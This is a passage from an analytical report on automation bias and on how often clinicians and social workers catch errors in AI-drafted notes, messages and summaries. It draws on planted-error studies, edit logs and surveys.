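Experienced radiologists were vulnerable too, not just students, who may simply lack experience. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. They assigned each image a category on a standard scale of how suspicious it looked. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

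Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience therefore helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong.

These figures do not estimate what happens in a clinic. The AI system was simulated, no patient depended on the answers, and a real product that made 12 wrong suggestions in 40 would not stay in use for long. The study also compared readings made with good and bad suggestions but included none made without a suggestion, so the fall combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice.

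Almost a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, so the rarity of errors cannot explain the result. This high error rate is not clearly a weakness of the study, because a lower, more realistic rate might have produced a larger effect. Radiologists who keep seeing poor suggestions have more reason to stop trusting them, and Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that highly accurate automation makes people worse at catching its failures.

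Dratsch and colleagues tested mainly errors of commission. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study that tested errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers from the National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the set of cases with errors, but it included unaided readings, which the study by Dratsch and colleagues lacked.

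A much larger trial tested AI support in real screening of more than 100,000 Swedish women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people. The laboratory studies show the harm that can occur when the AI is wrong, but the Swedish trial shows that such cases can be few enough for the AI to help overall.

### Wrong advice from language models

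Sánchez describes a recent randomised trial that used technology closer to that behind AI drafts. In it, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model whenever they chose. One group received suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors in half of its cases, while the other received the model's suggestions unaltered. The physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately.

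All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, so knowing how such models fail was not enough to protect them. The course may still have helped, because the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Unlike a GP who reads a draft minutes after an appointment, the physicians also knew they were in a study and had no patient in front of them.

The term "automation bias" may overstate the machine's role. Sánchez cites another experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. By the test in the table above, this suggests a general willingness to follow advice rather than a special trust in machines. The distinction matters when interpreting studies of AI drafts, because reviewers who miss errors in them might miss as many in a colleague's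 drafts.

Professionals can also fail to follow good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked on complex cases, and those with access to GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model scored 92% on its own, so the physicians could have scored higher by making better use of its answers. The trial did not establish why they didn't, but one suggestion is that they dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression. Similarly, in a study by Lyell and colleagues, students overrode correct alerts and prescribed the dangerous medicine.

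### From advice to drafts

All of these experiments concern advice on what to do. A reviewer of a draft has to judge whether the text accurately describes what happened, and there are reasons to think this could be harder or easier than judging advice.

One reason to expect people to miss more errors in notes than in alerts is that a note may make dozens of statements in the same confident tone, with nothing to mark the one that is wrong. An alert concerns one medicine, and the user has to respond to it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, argues that people easily overlook fabrications because accepting the output takes the least mental effort. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent writing conveys more confidence than is justified, but found no study that tested this directly.

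Errors are also rarer per sentence than in any of the experiments. The census by Fox and colleagues found about 265 distinct errors in 565 notes under its strict standard. If a note makes 30 statements, that is roughly one error for every 64 statements. A reviewer could read several notes in a row without meeting an error, and learn that checking seldom finds anything. Holm and colleagues add that heavy workloads and time pressure, both common in public services, make automation bias more likely. Interruptions did not affect the prescribing students, which is some evidence against this, though an interruption in a quiet experiment is milder than the pressure of a busy clinic.

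The strongest counterargument is that the reviewer of a scribe's draft usually heard the conversation, whereas the radiologists had to interpret an ambiguous image. This makes a GP more like the clinicians in the review by Goddard and colleagues who had first reached the correct answer themselves and gave it up only 6% to 11% of the time. The comparison is loose, because the tasks differed and a decision is easier to remember than a passing remark. But it gives reason to expect far fewer errors of commission than the 65% in the flight simulator, at least for facts the GP remembers clearly.

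The machine can also affect what people remember, though. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report in *Automation Bias* that pilots who described their decisions after simulated flights were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who shuts down an engine because of a fire alert may later falsely recall other signs of fire. Similarly, a GP who reads "chest clear" in a draft might falsely remember listening to the chest. The cockpit study doesn't show how often this happens with notes, but it would be most likely with routine examinations, which a doctor would expect to have done.

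Checking a machine's reading of a heart tracing is much like reviewing a draft, because the software writes an interpretation and the clinician can compare it with the tracing. *Black Box Warning* reports that in one study of real patients, clinicians accepted the software's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in about a quarter of cases. In about a tenth of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs. The clinicians evidently rejected most of the wrong diagnoses, which is a better result than most of the laboratory experiments would suggest.

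A second objection to the transfer is that officials may follow an algorithm selectively or distrust it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022). Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, they were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, which the researchers call selective adherence. Civil servants in the last experiment did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had made officials more alert.

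This is good evidence that officials don't defer to a machine just because it is a machine. It is weaker evidence that they would catch its errors, since they could defer equally to a machine and an expert, as the physicians given wrong advice did. Selective adherence could also bias records. A social worker might question a draft that calls a calm father aggressive, but accept the word if they already expected him to be aggressive. Errors that match the reviewer's expectations would then be the most likely to remain, and the reviewed record would be more slanted than a count of its errors suggests.

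### What to expect when people review notes

Together, the experiments suggest that reviewers will miss a substantial share of the errors they are able to recognise, and that this share will vary with the reviewer, the type of error and the timing of the check. A GP who reads a note straight after the appointment should usually catch a surprising mistake about something memorable, such as a transplant that the patient never had. The same GP should catch fewer errors in numbers and routine findings, and fewer errors of any kind after seeing several more patients. Caseworkers who see a summary before they open the file should do worse still, because they haven't formed their own view to compare it with. Experience should raise the detection rate, but not close to 100%.

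Reviewers are also likely to miss more omissions than fabrications. In a study by Lyell and colleagues, students missed 77.8% of the dangerous medicines that the software failed to flag and followed 64.3% of its false alerts. But compared with having no alerts, false alerts added more errors than missing alerts did, because students working without alerts often missed a dangerous medicine and rarely withheld a safe one. By analogy, a reviewer may overlook many gaps in a note whoever wrote it, but would probably never have written an invented finding.

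A less intuitive prediction is that the detection rate will fall as scribes improve. Consider again the reviewers who check all 1,000 drafts and miss 100 of the 200 errors. Suppose a better scribe makes only 60 errors, and the reviewers, who have come to trust it, catch a quarter of them. The record then contains 45 errors instead of 100, but the reviewers catch only 15 errors where they used to catch 100, and they would be poorly prepared if an update made the scribe worse.

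Researchers can test most of this by planting errors in text, if they include a comparison group. To separate automation bias from gaps in knowledge and general carelessness, a study would need to give two similar groups of reviewers the same text, telling one group that AI wrote it and the other that a colleague did. If both groups missed as many errors, the cause would lie in reviewing finished text, and replacing the AI scribe with a human note-taker would not remove it.

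## Whether reviewers notice planted errors

Planting errors in drafts is the most direct way to test whether reviewers notice mistakes. Researchers know how many errors they planted, so they can calculate the share that reviewers catch. Counting corrections alone does not give a detection rate. If a GP corrects three mistakes in a week's notes, the notes may have contained three mistakes or thirty.

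### What a fair test needs

Researchers have to be sure that each planted error is really an error, which is hard with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note. A panel of AI models rejected 55 of them, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A reviewer who accepts such a note may not have missed an error.

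The text around a planted error also has to be accurate. If a reviewer flagged a genuine mistake that wasn't planted, the study would wrongly record a false alarm. The same team had AI models compare 98 clinicians' notes of mock consultations with the transcripts, and the models found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

Reviewers also need roughly their normal workload, because a GP checking one note in a quiet room may read more carefully than the same GP checking 20 after a clinic. They shouldn't know how many drafts are flawed. Ideally they shouldn't know that the study is about errors, since people who expect mistakes will look for them. A cover story like the one Berdahl and colleagues gave their emergency doctors would help.

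Finally, the study has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who marked every sentence as doubtful would catch every planted error without distinguishing the wrong sentences from the correct ones.

### Twenty doctors and 18 messages

The planted-error study closest to everyday review of AI drafts is about replies to patients, not notes. Many American patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some health systems now use AI to draft the replies. In the usual arrangement, the software shows a draft below the patient's message, and the clinician either edits it or writes a reply from scratch, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025).

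Joshua Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check AI-drafted replies to patients in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They recruited 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area. The physicians came from 13 clinical sites, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages*. In a simulation, each physician received 18 patient messages with AI drafts and edited the drafts before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained a significant error.

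Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes all four erroneous drafts. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave out-of-date guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. The third patient had urgent signs of a possible blood clot, but the draft did not treat them as urgent. The fourth draft gave general advice about stomach viruses in response to a message about a child with typical signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

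For each of the four errors, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to respond properly, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Only five noticed the child's ketoacidosis. On average, the physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors. One physician corrected all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one uncorrected.

Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft without changing a word. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, four to eight must have edited the draft but left the error in. An employer that treats edits as proof of checking would have counted these physicians as careful reviewers.

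The physicians' opinions would have been no better a guide. In a survey after the task, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Since 19 of the 20 physicians had sent an error, at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had sent one.

### How much weight the study can bear

The miss rate of two-thirds is more informative than the finding that all but one physician sent at least one error, because each physician had four chances to do so. Even a reviewer who caught 80% of errors would send at least one of the four about 59% of the time. The miss rate comes from a small sample, however. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true share among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The small number of errors is a bigger limitation, because four different errors might have been much easier or harder to spot.

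Biro and colleagues also measured whether physicians corrected an error before sending the reply, rather than whether they noticed it. A physician who saw the misspelled medicine but decided that the patient would understand it anyway would therefore count as having missed it. This is unlikely to explain the ketoacidosis result, because a physician who recognised the danger would not leave the family with advice about a stomach bug.

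Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. That is plausible, but every physician saw 14 sound drafts and four flawed ones, so the study could not test whether a different mix would have changed the result. It also had no group writing replies without drafts. Some doctors might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach virus even without a draft, and the study cannot separate them from the doctors whom the draft misled.

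Some evidence suggests that drafts shape what doctors write. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which six cancer doctors answered 100 invented patient messages with and without drafts from GPT-4. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited. In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) cite the same experiment and note that the doctors' assisted replies resembled the drafts in content, which suggests that the doctors may have adopted the AI's assessment. In a trial with real patients, however, physicians kept the drafts' pleasantries but substantively changed the rest.

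The message study used a more realistic error rate than most studies. Errors affected 22% of its drafts, close to the 24.8% of scribe notes in which Fox and colleagues found errors after excluding invented names and dates. Many other tests put errors in half of the texts, which probably keeps readers more alert.

### With the source beside the draft

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested whether reviewers do much better when they can consult the full source, as part of evaluating a tool that highlights likely errors in medical summaries. (The tool is unrelated to the organisation CARE, cited earlier for its figures on GPs and councils.) Three clinicians did 75 reviews, 38 of them without the tool. They had an AI summary and its source, either a visit transcript or the records of a hospital stay, and highlighted important content that the summary had left out.

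Without help, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions and averaged 11.4 minutes per review. At that pace, a GP would need almost four hours to check 20 notes. The clinicians also knew to look for omissions, which a GP at the end of a clinic may not be doing. For both reasons, 50.4% looks optimistic for ordinary work.

However, the omissions in Bedi and colleagues' study were made by an AI summariser, not planted. They used a second model, GPT-5, to classify which missing sentences were important, with a human-written summary as the guide. Some of the omissions the clinicians "missed" may therefore be ones they saw and considered unimportant.

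Bedi and colleagues had two other clinicians label the omissions in a sample of documents, then measured agreement with a score that equals 1 when two sets of labels match exactly. For transcripts of visits, agreement was 0.72 between the two clinicians and 0.66 between the clinicians and the model. For hospital records, it was 0.85 and 0.80. If a careful clinician marked as many omissions as the model did, the two would share only about 66% to 80% of them, so it is fairer to compare the reviewers' 50.4% with that range than with 100%.

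The number of omissions per document was also very high. The hospital records averaged 115 sentences, and by the model's count nearly half of these, about 56, were important and missing from the summary. The visits averaged about six omissions. For a clinician, highlighting 28 of 56 missing sentences is quite different from a GP noticing that a note leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy.

### With only the text to go on

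Radiologists have taken part in several planted-error studies, mostly as a benchmark for AI proofreaders. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 12 radiologists read 100 reports written in Chinese by other radiologists. Half of the reports contained a total of 64 planted errors, such as "right" in place of "left" or centimetres in place of millimetres.

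The best reader, a senior radiologist, found 94% of the errors, and the worst, a trainee, found 36%. On average, the four senior radiologists found 81%, the four in the middle grade 68%, and the four trainees 45%. They raised false alarms on only 2% to 8% of reports, so the high detection rates did not come from flagging everything. Experience made a large difference here, as it did among the radiologists who read mammograms with misleading AI suggestions. A service that has its most junior staff check drafts can probably expect a detection rate nearer the bottom of this range.

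Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Shen and colleagues also gave some readers 100 reports from two other hospitals, including 50 that had failed those hospitals' own quality control. A trainee found 61.7% of the 60 errors in this set, and a middle-grade radiologist found 71.7%. These rates are slightly higher than those for planted errors. This is limited evidence because there was only one reader at each level, but it gives no sign that planting errors made the test unfairly hard.

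Results also vary between studies of similar tasks. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites an earlier test in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors planted in radiology reports and junior radiologists caught 80.0%. Shen and colleagues cite another test, on reports of head scans, in which human readers caught only 33% to 69%. A single detection rate for radiologists would hide most of this variation, and the same is probably true of social workers or GPs.

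Ben Abacha and colleagues tested doctors on a wider range of clinical text. They built a collection of 3,848 texts, each either correct or containing exactly one error. Most come from medical exam questions into which annotators inserted a wrong answer, and the rest are real American hospital notes in which medical students replaced a correct term with a wrong one. Two doctors judged 569 of these texts without a source to consult. One correctly classified 80% of them as flawed or sound, and the other 72%. On the exam-based texts alone, they scored 81% and 69%.

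Medical knowledge can expose the kind of errors in this collection. In one text, a young man collapses during a baseball game and is diagnosed with a narrowed heart valve, although the examination points to a thickened heart muscle. In the hospital notes, each planted error had to contradict at least two other passages. If an AI scribe writes 7.0% when the patient said 7.7%, the error creates no such contradiction, so a doctor could do very well on these texts and still approve the scribe's note.

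### Why the percentages measure different things

| Study | What the reviewer had | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Patient's message and AI draft | Errors corrected before sending | About 33% |
| Bedi and colleagues | Full source and AI summary | Naturally occurring omissions highlighted | 50.4% |
| Shen and colleagues | Report written by a radiologist | Planted errors found | 36% to 94% |
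| Ben Abacha and colleagues | Clinical text with no source | Texts correctly classified as flawed or sound | 72% and 80% |

In the last column, the figure of one third for messages is the share of errors doctors caught, but the figure of three-quarters for notes, in the last row, is their accuracy, so the two can't be compared directly. Accuracy counts sound texts correctly left alone as well as flawed texts correctly flagged. About half of the texts were flawed, so a doctor who called every one of them flawed would have scored about 50%.

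Accuracy also depends heavily on how common errors are. Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of flawed notes and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. If five notes in 100 contain an error, this reviewer will catch four of them, raise 19 false alarms and have an accuracy of 80%. A colleague who signs all 100 notes unread will catch no errors but have an accuracy of 95%, because 95 of the notes are sound.

Reviewers can also recognize that a text is flawed without finding the error. The first of the two doctors correctly classified 76% of the hospital notes as sound or flawed. The figure drops to 42% if flawed notes count only when the doctor also identified the sentence containing the error. In about a third of the notes, then, the doctor correctly said that something was wrong but pointed to the wrong place.

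In one of the texts based on exam questions, a woman has anaemia, heartburn and a fast pulse. The planted error is a stool test instead of a referral for an endoscopy. The first doctor flagged the text only because it didn't mention follow-up of an earlier cervical biopsy, and the second doctor passed it as correct. In a real review, the first doctor would have added a line about the biopsy and signed the note with the stool test still in it.

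### Whether omissions are harder to spot

In the planted-error studies so far, reviewers have caught omissions about as often as fabrications, although the experiments on automation bias gave reason to expect that they would miss more omissions. In the message study, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of both the factual errors and the omissions, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Shen's 12 radiologists caught about 62% of the omissions and about 62% of the wrongly inserted words. The paper's detailed results show that individual radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of the omissions, but its abstract gives 25% for one trainee.

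But these omissions left clues. In the message study, the signs of ketoacidosis were in the child's message, next to the draft that did not address them. In the radiology study, an omission might be a missing "no" before "fracture", or a problem described in the findings but left out of the impression, which a reader could catch by comparing the two sections on the same page. If an AI scribe leaves out a patient's remark about chest pain, the note may contain no such clue.

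Bedi's clinicians faced omissions closer to this kind, and they missed half of them even with the source open. The study doesn't report how many fabrications they caught unaided, so it can't show whether omissions were harder to catch. Partial omissions may be harder still. For example, a note might mention an allergy in passing but leave it out of the allergy list, and a reviewer who remembers reading about it may feel that the note has covered it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found no published figure for how often people catch omissions of this sort.

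### Nobody seems to have tested social workers or the police

All the reviewers in these studies were clinicians. No published study appears to have tested whether social workers, police officers, court staff or civil servants notice errors planted in AI drafts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* collects the published figures on how often people catch omissions, all of them medical. A council or police force that says its staff will catch the errors in AI drafts therefore has no measured detection rate for its own profession to support that claim.

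The medical figures may not apply well to social care. Many errors in a clinical note concern a dose, a date or a side of the body, which a reviewer can check with one look at the source. Errors in a social care record often concern tone, certainty or who said what. If a neighbour suspects that a father drinks and the draft records that he drinks, a reviewer has to notice the change of certainty in a sentence that contains no wrong fact. The mistake would be easy to miss and could affect a decision about the man's children.

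Such errors are also harder to plant, because experienced professionals may disagree about whether a phrase is a distortion or a fair summary. Clinicians disagree about which omissions matter. A study of social workers would need several of them to agree in advance on each planted error, and would probably have to leave out the most debatable ones. Its detection rate would then apply only to the clearer errors.

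Within medicine, no published study seems to have planted errors in notes of meetings that the reviewers attended, although most notes written by AI scribes are reviewed by someone who was there. The physicians in the study by Taylor and colleagues did review notes of their own appointments, but nobody knew how many errors those notes contained, so the study could not produce a detection rate.

This is probably because planting errors in real patients' notes is risky. A false allergy could harm the patient if the doctor misses it and the researchers don't remove it in time. Mock appointments would avoid this. A GP could see several actors in a row and review the draft notes, some with planted errors, either right after each appointment or at the end of the session. Comparing the two timings would show how quickly the advantage of having been there fades. The same design would work for social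 workers after mock home visits.

An agency could use closed cases to test how well caseworkers check file summaries. DBS has already tested its referral tool on real cases, so it could remove one important fact from some summaries and count how many caseworkers find it in the file. A second group of caseworkers, given the same files without summaries, would show whether the summaries make caseworkers more likely to miss the fact. That comparison would address Illingworth's main worry about the tool far better than an accuracy figure for the summaries.

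### How far message drafts can stand in for notes

The message study fairly closely matches the situation of a reviewer who was not at the meeting. Like Biro's physicians, a medical secretary tidying a clinic letter reads fluent text about someone they have not just spoken to. A DBS caseworker checking a summary does much the same, but the task is harder because the source is a file that may run to dozens of pages, while the physicians had only a short message to read. A detection rate of one-third could be too optimistic for such reviewers.

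The match is less close for a GP who held the consultation. A physician could catch the ketoacidosis only by making a diagnosis that the draft had missed. A GP checking a scribe's note has already made the diagnosis and only has to see whether the note records it, so the GP should do better on the main points of the appointment. But at least 13 of the 20 physicians let through the misspelled medicine, which is the planted error most like a scribe's mistake and needed no diagnosis to catch.

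Other differences make notes harder to check. A note is usually longer than a reply to a patient and covers many more facts. A doctor may also read a reply more closely because the patient will see it within minutes, whereas it could be months before anyone opens the note. Doctors can also ignore a draft reply they dislike, and in the trials with real patients that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used only about 12% to 36% of the drafts. But a GP who has let a scribe listen to the whole appointment has usually taken few notes, so has more reason to work from the draft.

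For GPs, the study is good evidence that capable doctors can miss serious errors in short, fluent AI text, but a poor basis for an exact detection rate. A service that needs a figure for planning would do better with a range. The lower end could be the roughly one-third of errors that Biro's physicians caught, and the upper end the 81% that Shen's senior radiologists found when their only task was to proofread. If reviewers checked all 1,000 drafts in full and the drafts contained 200 recognisable errors, about 40 to 130 of them would still enter the record.

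## How much checking happens at work

Reviewers can only catch errors in drafts they read. Planted-error studies measure how often reviewers notice errors, but not how much of the AI-written text a GP or social worker reads on an ordinary working day.

An employer could observe how long reviewers spend on drafts, what share of drafts they read, what share they edit, and how many errors remain in the records they sign. Software can easily log time and edits, but both are weak evidence about errors. Suppose one GP compares an accurate draft with her memory of the appointment and signs it after a minute without changing anything. Another spends six minutes rewording the family history and overlooks a halved dose of paracetamol. The second GP would look more careful in the logs. To count the remaining errors, someone has to compare signed records with the recordings, which is slow, and impossible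 once a service has deleted the recordings.

### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, held 39 interviews across 17 councils in England and Scotland in 2025, according to CASCAIDr. Most were with social workers who had used AI scribes, and others were with managers who bought or evaluated the tools. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, said in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* that some social workers spent two minutes reading a draft for glaring errors before pasting it into the council's system. Others, he said, checked line by line and took so long that the scribe saved them no time. CASCAIDr mentions staff who checked for an hour, and Parker wrote in Global Government Forum that some spent hours.

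This range may partly reflect the type of document, since a full assessment takes longer to check than a note of a phone call. But Bruff also found very little agreement on what checking should involve. Two minutes is enough time to read a page and notice a wrong name, but not to compare the page with an hour's conversation.

Some of the errors social workers described were serious. One draft reported suicidal ideation in a client who had "at no point" talked about it, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. CARE writes that erroneous warnings of this kind have appeared in official records, but in the case Bruff described, the social worker removed the passage before it reached the council's system. Other drafts garbled what children had said. Bruff gave the example of a document that mentioned the weather or someone's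 pets instead of recording that the parents were having intense arguments and the child was distressed.

Some errors got through. One interviewee had seen wrong names and a conversation about a cat left in a child's file because a colleague had not proofread the note properly. Nobody told the Institute that errors had survived in their own records, but several had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' work. Even honest staff would be likely to answer this way, because people don't know about the errors they miss. A manager who asks staff whether they catch the errors will therefore get a reassuring answer from nearly all of them.

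We can't estimate an error rate from the interviews, because the Institute did not choose its interviewees at random and relied on their accounts instead of comparing records with conversations. An account of one invented passage also doesn't show how many sound notes the same social worker signed that month. Most of the councils couldn't supply an error rate either, because they had evaluated the tools by hours saved, assessments completed and waiting lists. One social worker told the Institute that her team discussed how much time the scribe had saved "rather than a quality aspect".

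AI scribes halved the time some social workers spent producing documents, but saved others only two or three minutes here and there. One social worker reported seeing four times as many people a month, and another had stopped working on a laptop late at night and at weekends. Neurodivergent staff found the tools particularly helpful. Some interviewees thought the scribe recorded things they would otherwise have forgotten, and Parker accepts that its output may be at least as good as a stretched social worker's own notes. A council could therefore have good reasons to keep a scribe that makes errors.

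Time saved is a poor measure of success when the reviewer decides how much checking to do. Suppose two social workers each used to spend an hour writing up a visit. With a scribe, one checks the draft for 50 minutes and saves ten, and the other reads it for two minutes and saves 58. A council that counts only hours saved would treat the second as the model. One manager wanted to find out whether social workers with scribes could make two home visits a day instead of one, according to Professional Social Work Magazine. A second visit would use up time that the careful social worker needs for checking, which is why Parker argues that councils should set aside part of the time saved for review.

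*Making Visible, Making Invisible* (Joung, Nam and colleagues) describes a two-week trial in South Korea in which four social workers who support older people at home used an AI scribe called Care Fish. They found and corrected errors while re-entering the notes into their existing systems. Re-entering a note gives the reviewer a reason to read it, but moving text between systems doesn't guarantee a careful check, since some British social workers paste in a draft after two minutes. The trial was small and didn't count the errors the social workers missed, so it can't provide a detection rate.

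It also found that social workers compared their own observations with the recording and with the citations that Care Fish generated, and gave both a kind of authority. A social worker who noticed an empty fridge might give it less weight because nobody had mentioned it aloud. The reviewer's memory is often the only check on what a recording leaves out, so reviewers who defer to these sources could miss some omissions.

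### A hospital survey that asked for a percentage

In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed physicians, nurses and public health specialists at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2026. Of the 126 people whose answers they analysed, 56 used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week. On average, these regular users said they checked 70.3% of outputs line by line before putting them in the record. Their answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.5 percentage points.

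This is the closest available figure to a measurement of coverage, but it is probably too high. People tend to overstate how careful they are, and the analysis includes only 40% of the staff invited. Staff who check a note line by line also might not open the patient's file.

The task also differed from checking a scribe's note. Almost nine in ten of the regular users worked with ChatGPT, mostly to write referral letters and discharge summaries or to translate documents. Someone who has just typed the facts into a chatbot remembers them better than a GP reviewing notes after a clinic remembers a morning of conversations.

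Users who trusted the tools more tended to check less. The correlation was −0.31, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 would mean that more trust always went with less checking. With only 56 users, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.53 and −0.06. It is also unclear which causes which. Trust may lead people to check less, as research on complacency would predict, but people who check little will also find few errors and have little reason to lose trust.

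The same problem affects another of the survey's findings. Almost two-thirds of the regular users had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care. These users said they checked 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% for users who hadn't. Stoiacovici and colleagues think this fits the idea that experiencing a failure makes people more careful. It could equally be that people who check more find more errors.

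The outputs that staff did not check may have been the less important ones. A doctor could sensibly reach 70% by checking every discharge summary and only skimming general information leaflets. Another could reach 70% by checking carefully in the morning and not at all in the afternoon. The survey can't distinguish between the two, and the formula for errors caught gives the same result for both.

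### What the edits reveal

Edit logs show how often reviewers change notes without relying on self-reports. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that physicians in the UC Davis pilot left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) entirely unedited. The physicians produced 7,545 notes with the AI scribe, but because of technical problems the vendor could supply note-by-note figures for only those 960, nearly all from family practice and internal medicine.

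An unedited note may be correct. When the same physicians rated 356 drafts, they found nothing wrong with 68%. If they had edited only to fix errors, they would have left about two-thirds of their notes unedited instead of 15%. Most of the editing must therefore have served other purposes, such as changing the style or adding information the AI did not have.

Some of the 143 unedited notes probably contained errors. If errors were as common in them as in the rated drafts, about 46 would have had one. The real number could be lower, because physicians had less reason to edit a good draft, or higher, because physicians rating the drafts would have missed errors about anything they had forgotten. Taylor and colleagues did not link the ratings to the edits, so the real number can't be determined from their data.

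The amount of editing is also hard to interpret, because a small change can matter more than a large one. The vendor divided the number of words added, deleted or replaced by the length of the final note. In a 200-word note, correcting an HbA1c of 7.0% to 7.7% would count as a change of 0.5%, while rewriting a 20-word account of the patient's journey to the clinic would count as 10%. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, although all of them used the same scribe. Specialty may explain some of the difference, since the median was 34.4% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine) and 8.3% in family practice, but the otolaryngology figure comes from only 21 notes.

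*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* points out that a score for a whole note doesn't show which content the clinician changed. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* gives slightly more detail by counting additions and deletions separately. Across 248 notes, doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero, so they removed nothing from at least half of the notes.

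The additions suggest that doctors read the drafts with some idea of what should be there, although many of the added words may have been findings nobody had said aloud. The lack of deletions may mean that this scribe rarely invented anything. If it invented as much as the scribes in the census by Fox and colleagues, however, many fabrications went into the record.

Some employers treat editing as evidence of review. At the CELCIS webinar, the head of social work in Dumfries and Galloway said that staff must edit every note and that managers check that the records do not look AI-written. Staff could meet both requirements by changing a few phrases, without comparing the note with the conversation.

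Logs of AI-drafted messages are also hard to interpret because staff can ignore a draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. Use of the drafts was low, at 19.4%, though changes to the prompt raised it from 12% to 20%. The low figure could mean that staff read the drafts critically and rejected most of them, or that they never read them. The software also wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, which gave staff unnecessary text to deal with.

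### Whether checking uses up the time saved

If careful checking takes as long as writing, a reviewer can save time only by checking less. The Dartmouth press release *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend more time editing AI-drafted replies than they would have spent writing the replies themselves, but the study behind it did not time anyone.

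In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) instead estimated how much editing AI drafts would need. They compared the drafts with clinicians' own replies to the same messages and counted what a clinician would have to delete and add to turn the draft into their reply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, did best among the general commercial models they tested. About 20% of the content in its drafts could stay, and the drafts covered about 43% of what the clinicians had written. The team combined the two percentages into a single score and estimated that the best models would reduce editing by 25% to 26% compared with starting from nothing.

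The estimate for the best models comes from 100 partly synthetic messages. The press release describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations, but the team used almost all of them to train models.

On 40 of those messages, the team also tried using one clinician's reply as the draft for another. That reduced the estimated editing by only 24%, so by this measure the best AI drafts were about as useful as a colleague's. Clinicians evidently write very different replies to the same patient, and many of their changes to AI drafts may be a matter of preference. Other changes are clinically important. When a 32-year-old woman on a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea, the AI suggested telling her that the medication might require a change of diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

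The estimate assumes that clinicians edit each draft until it matches what they would have written, but a busy doctor may send one that is merely acceptable. It also counts deletions and additions equally, although deleting a sentence is much quicker than writing one. A 26% cut in edits therefore can't be converted into minutes saved. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He suspects a doctor who has to change 75% of a draft would be better off starting again.

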